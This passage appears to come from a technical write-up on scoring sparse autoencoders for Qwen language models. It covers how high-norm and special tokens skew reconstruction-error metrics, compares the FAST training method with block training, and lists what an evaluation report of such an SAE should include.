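At layer 7, the score on all tokens ranks the two SAEs in the wrong order. If the features never learned to cancel one another on a spike, 100 of them probably add more error than 50. Content FVU also gets the order wrong (178 against 243), because much of this error lies outside PC1. At layer 18 the order is right, but the score on all tokens makes the improvement look twice as large as it is on ordinary text. The scores on all tokens and on ordinary text agree only at layer 30, where the SAEs appear to handle the spikes.

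An SAE can also lose its place because it reconstructs PC1 slightly less exactly than its rivals, as the whitened Qwen-2.5-7B SAE did.

For someone choosing among SAEs for one layer, the safest check is to rank them with and without the high-norm tokens. If the order and the gaps between scores stay about the same, the published scores are probably good enough for that choice. Comparisons between layers, models or suites require recalculating the scores with the same rule for excluding high-norm tokens. Even then, the scores depend on both the quality of the SAE and how hard the activations are to reconstruct.

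### A precedent for separate scores

In *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave special tokens their own error score. In the chat models they studied, these tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. Most SAE training joins texts and cuts them into equal-length blocks. Their method, FAST, instead feeds the model one whole dialogue at a time, and they compared it with block training on general text and on chat data.

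The paper's abstract reports an MSE of 0.6468 for FAST on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against 5.1985 and 1.5096 for the two kinds of block training. Li and colleagues report all their errors as base-2 logarithms, and these three cover only special tokens, for a standard ReLU SAE at layer 18. The next table converts the values back to MSE.

| Training method | MSE, special tokens | MSE, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
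| Blocks of general text | 36.7 | 4.0 |
| Blocks of chat data | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| FAST | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Compared with blocks of general text, FAST cut the error on special tokens by a factor of 23, rather than the factor of 8 calculated from the raw numbers in the abstract. It cut the error on all tokens by only about a third. Compared with blocks of chat data, it cut the error by 45% on special tokens and 6% on all tokens. A single average would have hidden most of the difference between these methods, and a score on special tokens alone would have exaggerated the benefit for ordinary text.

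Li and colleagues average the error within each dialogue and then over dialogues, so a token in a 100-token dialogue counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token dialogue. They also divide the error by the number of dimensions but not by the variance, so the values can't be compared between models or layers.

Special tokens are also not the same group as high-norm tokens. For their steering experiments, Li and colleagues recorded which features respond most strongly to each special token. In one FAST SAE for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the strongest feature had an average peak activation of 248 on the marker that opens a turn, while the strongest features on the closing marker and on the words "user" and "assistant" reached only 3 to 5. The opening marker probably stands out because it comes first in the dialogue. An average over special tokens would mix this apparent spike with tokens of ordinary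 norm. It would be cleaner to split tokens by norm and report special tokens separately where they matter.

### What to publish with a score

The evaluator first measures the median token norm on a calibration sample, then tries several multiples of it as cut-offs and records the share of tokens each one removes. If cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all remove the same tokens, as at layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, the choice between them doesn't matter. If the share suddenly drops to zero as the cut-off rises, as at layer 30, the cut-off is too high to remove the spikes. The mean used to score the kept tokens has to be computed from those tokens alone.

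The next table lists what a reader needs, filled in for the Qwen Scope SAE at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with $k = 50$.

| Item | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens left out of training | Extreme norms, cut-off unknown | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Evaluation text | WikiText in 128-token texts, up to 100,000 tokens | Delisle and Tan |
| Formula | Pooled over tokens | Delisle and Tan |
| Tokens left out of the score | Norm above 5 times the median (10 and 20 give the same result) | Delisle and Tan |
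| Share of tokens removed | 0.82% | Delisle and Tan |
| Mean used for the kept tokens | Their own mean | Inferred |
| PC1 share, all tokens and kept tokens | 99.10% and 2.54% | Delisle and Tan |
| FVU, all tokens | 0.225 | Delisle and Tan |
| FVU, kept tokens | 0.329 | Delisle and Tan |
| FVU, removed tokens | 0.22 to 0.23 | Calculated |
| Content FVU, all tokens and kept tokens | 20.8 and 0.337 | Delisle and Tan |
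| Splice cost, SAE output at every position | Missing | None |
| Splice cost, original activations at the removed positions | Missing | None |
| Scores on longer texts | Missing | None |

The entry for the mean is inferred from PC1's share of the kept tokens' variance, which was measured at 2.5%. With the old mean, the shift caused by the high-norm tokens would have made that share nearly half, so Delisle and Tan must have recalculated the mean after filtering.

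The FVU on removed tokens needs its own line because neither of the other two FVUs shows it. The 0.329 excludes the enormous errors this SAE makes on the first token of nearly every text. The 0.225 includes them, but a reader who saw only that number would take it for a measure of the ordinary tokens, which contribute less than 2% of the error.

For anyone who wants to run the model on the SAE's output, the most serious gap is the lack of data on how much splicing in that output degrades the model. Replacing every activation probably degrades it about as much as Delisle and Tan's filtered Qwen-2.5-7B SAE does, and leaving the original activations in place at the removed positions would probably avoid most of that. Measuring both cases takes two extra runs of the language model.

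The gap matters less for some uses the Qwen Team describes, because they don't require the SAE to reconstruct a first token. To steer a model, the team adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the existing activation, so the spike stays in the residual stream. To compare benchmarks, the team reads the active features only at the last token of each question.
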